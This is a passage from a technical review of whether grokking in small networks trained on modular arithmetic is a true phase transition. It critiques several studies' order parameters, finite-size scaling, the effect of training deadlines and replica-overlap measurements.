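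Their order parameter describes the network's internal representation. They feed the network sums it has not trained on, record the 128 numbers in its last hidden layer, and find the independent directions along which these numbers vary. The order parameter, which they call the spectral head–tail contrast, is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. If the top five hold 99% of the variance, the contrast is ln 99, or about 4.6. It rises when a network replaces diffuse activity with a few structured patterns, such as the waves that Nanda and colleagues found.

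The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination. That made 6,500 networks for addition. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 at eleven fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, again with 50 seeds.

| Result for addition | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
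| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Support for a transition over a crossover (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The contrast rose more steeply at larger p. The curves of U crossed near a common fraction, with no significant drift as p increased. The first sweep located the crossing only roughly, because the nearest fractions it tested were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. The estimate also depends on which crossings are counted; an earlier analysis of the same sweep put it at 0.411.

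To measure the fluctuations, Bi and colleagues took the variance of the contrast across the 50 seeds and found its peak for each p. They fitted these peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares fits by their squared errors and number of parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the errors. If there is one data point per prime, a ΔAIC of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and 16.8 means about 16 times.

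In the first sweep, subtraction and multiplication gave results similar to those for addition, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431 and ΔAIC values of 9.2 and 8.7.

### Why the order is unresolved

In the first sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolated to almost exactly zero, which Bi and colleagues read as a weak hint of a continuous transition. In the second, U became negative at the two largest primes, 307 and 397, and extrapolated to −0.67, which hints at a first-order transition. The two extrapolations differ by about 3.5 times their combined uncertainty, so a straight line in 1/p probably doesn't fit both sets of data.

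A first-order transition should also produce two groups of networks near the boundary, one on each side. Bi and colleagues looked for two peaks in the contrast at every combination in the second sweep and found only one peak each time. They conclude that there is a transition but that its order is unresolved.

Bi and colleagues' search for two peaks was not very sensitive where U is lowest. If two sharp phases produced the minimum of −0.67, the contrast would have to be about 4.2 times as high in one as in the other, and only about 5% of the networks, fewer than three out of 50, would be in the upper phase. One of the tests for two peaks required balanced numbers of networks on either side of a gap, so it would not have counted this split as two peaks. The groups should be more even at a slightly different training fraction, and Bi and colleagues found no second peak there either. But at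 p = 397, each 0.01 step in training fraction adds about 1,576 examples, so the fraction at which the groups are evenly matched could lie between those tested.

A few unusual networks could explain the negative values just as well. If 46 networks had a contrast of 1 and four had a contrast of 5, U would be −0.99, compared with 0.67 without those four. Running several hundred seeds at one or two fractions would distinguish a small second phase from a long tail.

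### How secure is the case against a crossover?

The growing fluctuations are weaker evidence than the ΔAIC values suggest. The levelling curve can be flat or nearly straight, but it can't bend upwards, so if the peaks grow faster than p over the tested range, a power law will fit better even if they level off at larger p. For example, p²/(p² + 1,000²) never exceeds 1, yet it grows 6.3-fold between p = 149 and p = 397, while p grows only 2.7-fold. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple form of crossover.

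Bi and colleagues also measure fluctuations differently from physicists. Physicists multiply the variance of the order parameter by the size of the system, and this factor usually makes the result grow at a transition. Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so the growth has to come from the variance itself. By the scaling formula above, however, the variance should stay constant or shrink as p increases, unless β is negative. One possible reason for the growth is that the difference in contrast between grokked and ungrokked networks widens with p. Dividing the variance by the square of that difference would test this.

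Because the contrast is a logarithm, it is negative whenever the top five directions hold less than half of the variance, although Bi and colleagues describe it as positive. It would be about −3.2 if all 128 directions were equally strong. This matters because U depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 3 from every value in the one-peak sample above lowers U from 0.61 to 0.17 without changing the sample's shape. U could therefore dip just because the average contrast passes close to zero. It is also not obvious that a logarithm should obey the scaling formula. If the underlying ratio is multiplied by a power of p, its logarithm shifts by a constant, which does not cancel in U. Bi and colleagues tried to make the curves for all sizes collapse onto one, as the formula requires, but the result depended on the method and they found no stable exponents.

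The fixed width also means that the network doesn't grow in proportion to the task. By a rough count, at a training fraction of 0.4 the network has about 360 weights per training example for p = 53 but only about 8 for p = 397. Bi and colleagues warn that capacity could become the bottleneck at values of p far beyond their range, but since this ratio falls 45-fold within the range, capacity may already have some influence there. Repeating part of the sweep at widths of 64 and 256 would show whether the crossing moves.

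### A boundary that may depend on the deadline

A network that has not grokked after 40,000 steps might do so later. Bi and colleagues treat the average contrast over the last 1,000 steps as the final state, but 1,000 steps without change are weak evidence that a memorising network will never grok. Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked when trained on 30% of the table at p = 113, well below the boundary of about 40%. Its architecture and settings were different, so the results don't conflict, but they show that the boundary doesn't depend on the arithmetic alone.

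The number of networks that grok can depend heavily on the epoch limit. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on 30% of the table for p = 113, with a limit of 40,000 epochs. Eleven grokked, all between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. With a limit of 28,000 epochs, none would have grokked, and with a limit above 40,000, all 16 might have.

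The deadline also affects the fluctuations. These are differences between networks that started from different random weights, whereas the fluctuations in a physical system at equilibrium come from heat. If all the networks follow the same path at different speeds, some will have grokked by the deadline and others will not, which produces a large variance without any critical fluctuations.

The best evidence for a transition in these data is that the curves for many different primes cross at nearly the same fraction, which slowness alone doesn't readily explain. The obvious check is to repeat the runs near the boundary with 80,000 and 160,000 steps. If the crossing stays near 0.42, it probably reflects where training ends up, but if it keeps moving to smaller fractions, it reflects how fast the networks learn.

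### What it means for the two earlier papers

Bi and colleagues argue that training loss and test accuracy, the two axes of Zhang and colleagues' landscape, cannot be order parameters because they measure a network's answers rather than its internal representation. This is too strict, since test accuracy does distinguish the phases. The objection still has some merit in practice, because accuracy is capped at 100%, which hides differences among networks that generalise.

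Bi and colleagues say that the negative values of U keep the first-order transition proposed by Rubin and colleagues possible, but that their own data don't show two coexisting phases. They also say that a shared crossing and growing fluctuations fit a transition more naturally than the general slowdown proposed by Zhang and colleagues. This second judgement depends on the assumption that training had finished. Even if it is right, much of Zhang and colleagues' case stands, because they reject only a first-order transition. A continuous transition in the training fraction, with slow training on both sides of it, would be consistent with both sets of results.

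### Exact exponents without a barrier

In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) used training time as the control parameter and derived exact critical exponents for solvable models. Their simplest model learns a single threshold b that should separate positive from negative numbers. The two classes have a gap from −ε to ε between them, and gradient descent moves b exponentially towards the average of the training inputs.

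Suppose this average is 0, b starts at 1, ε = 0.1, and the smallest positive training example is 0.3. Without regularisation, b = e^(−t). The training error reaches zero when b falls to 0.3, at t = 1.2. The test error reaches zero only when b falls to 0.1, at t = 2.3. Between those times, the model classifies every training example correctly but gets unseen numbers between 0.1 and b wrong.

The test error falls linearly just before t = 2.3 and stays at zero afterwards. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this kink a second-order transition with an exponent of 1. In a second model, the examples fill two balls in D dimensions, and near the transition the test error scales as the time remaining until it reaches zero, raised to the power (D + 1)/2. The exponent is 1.5 for D = 2 and 5.5 for D = 10, so the error approaches zero more gently in higher dimensions.

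The kink comes from the sharp edge of the data. If the classes thinned out gradually and overlapped slightly, the test error would never reach zero and there would be no kink. The loss in these models also has a single valley, so the network has no barrier to cross. Delayed generalisation with an exact singularity in time can therefore occur without a barrier or two competing phases.

Žunkovič and Ilievski also report a first-order transition, in a model that learns a cellular automaton (a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours). With part of the model fixed at its ideal values, the average error drops suddenly by 1/4, because there are four possible pairs of neighbours. But the training data contain all eight possible inputs, and training and test error drop together, so this is not grokking in the usual sense. In both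 cases, "first-order" describes curves over training time, whereas Rubin and colleagues derived an equilibrium transition.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, likewise treat the training epoch as a kind of temperature. They trained 30 of Gromov's two-layer networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, on addition modulo 97. Their order parameter is the sum of the squared weights. They arranged the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together, merged neighbours in pairs, and measured how the couplings changed. This is a version of the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to calculate critical exponents. The exponents it gave agreed with direct estimates to within 1–10%.

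The agreement doesn't establish a continuous transition, because the analysis assumes the scaling laws of such a transition. The method should multiply each independent combination of couplings by a positive factor. Chen and colleagues obtained factors of 1.57 and −1.62, and the usual theory doesn't easily explain the negative one. They also measured fluctuations by comparing networks with different seeds at the same epoch. All 30 networks reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so small differences in learning speed could account for some of the peak in the variance.

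### Larger networks on a fixed task

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) varied the size of the network instead of the task. The eight networks had between 81 and 2,001 weights and learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In Wang's method, any weight with an unusually large gradient passes part of it to its neighbours on an artificial graph, which can set off an avalanche. For a network with N weights, the largest avalanche grew roughly as N^0.90 before the network learned the task and as N^1.20 afterwards.

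The change in the exponent is measurable, but XOR has only four possible inputs. Wang used all of them for both training and testing, so these runs have no gap between memorising and generalising. Wang cites a companion study that found the same change in a transformer that groks on addition modulo 59. But an exponent that rises gradually through 1 is not a singularity, and Wang's avalanche measurements don't test whether the transition is first-order.

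### Comparing independently trained networks

Opus and Lu mainly wanted to test for an effect known from spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. When many copies of an ordinary magnet are prepared in the same phase, every pair is about equally similar. In some glasses, these similarities, called overlaps, vary widely from pair to pair or fall into several groups. A change to this pattern during grokking would be more specific evidence of glassy behaviour than slow training is.

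Opus and Lu trained 64 transformers on tables for p = 113, in four groups of 16. Three groups trained on addition, using 25%, 30% or 40% of the table. None of the networks grokked at 25%, 11 did at 30%, and all 16 did at 40%. The fourth group were given random answers to memorise, as a control. Only the 40% group had enough grokked networks for the planned comparison. Before grokking, pairs of these networks had memorised the same examples but agreed on only 2.3% of the unseen sums. Afterwards they agreed on all of them.

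Comparing weights is harder than comparing answers, because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Opus and Lu therefore reordered the neurons to make each pair of networks match as closely as possible. But their program moved the neurons' weights without moving their biases (the constants added to each neuron's input), which changed what the networks computed. The measurements also failed a precision check that the researchers had set in advance, so under their own rules the result was "undetermined".

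The spread of the overlaps rose 5.6-fold during grokking, from 0.0044 to 0.0247, which could be a real change or a result of the faulty matching. A test for several groups of overlaps found no significant change, but a later simulation showed that the test could not detect differences of the size simulated. The study therefore supports neither a glass nor an ordinary phase. The experiment would be worth repeating at several values of p with a corrected matching procedure.

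### A threshold at one size

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured almost the same property of a network as Bi and colleagues. Their spectral entropy is 1 when activity in the last hidden layer varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. This entropy describes the activity of a single network and is unrelated to Boltzmann entropy. They trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. The entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the networks grokked, and they interpret 0.609 as a critical threshold.

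They report that every network crossed the entropy threshold of 0.609 before it generalised. But in their own repeat with five seeds, three networks grokked at entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, while the entropy was still falling towards the threshold. In another comparison, at p = 41, the entropy of a simpler network without attention fell to 0.15, but the network did not generalise within 80,000 steps, so low spectral entropy is not enough for generalisation.

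Truong and colleagues also mixed the representations of different examples during training, which keeps the entropy high. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. The delay suggests that the concentration of activity matters, although the mixing may have disrupted training in other ways.

These results don't show whether the fall in entropy is a transition or a crossover, because the threshold comes from networks trained at one modulus. The repeat runs also grokked anywhere between 9,200 and 26,500 steps, so a curve averaged over seeds would look more gradual than the change in any one network. The finite-size test would require measuring the final entropy at several training fractions for each of several prime moduli p, and checking whether the fall becomes steeper as p increases.
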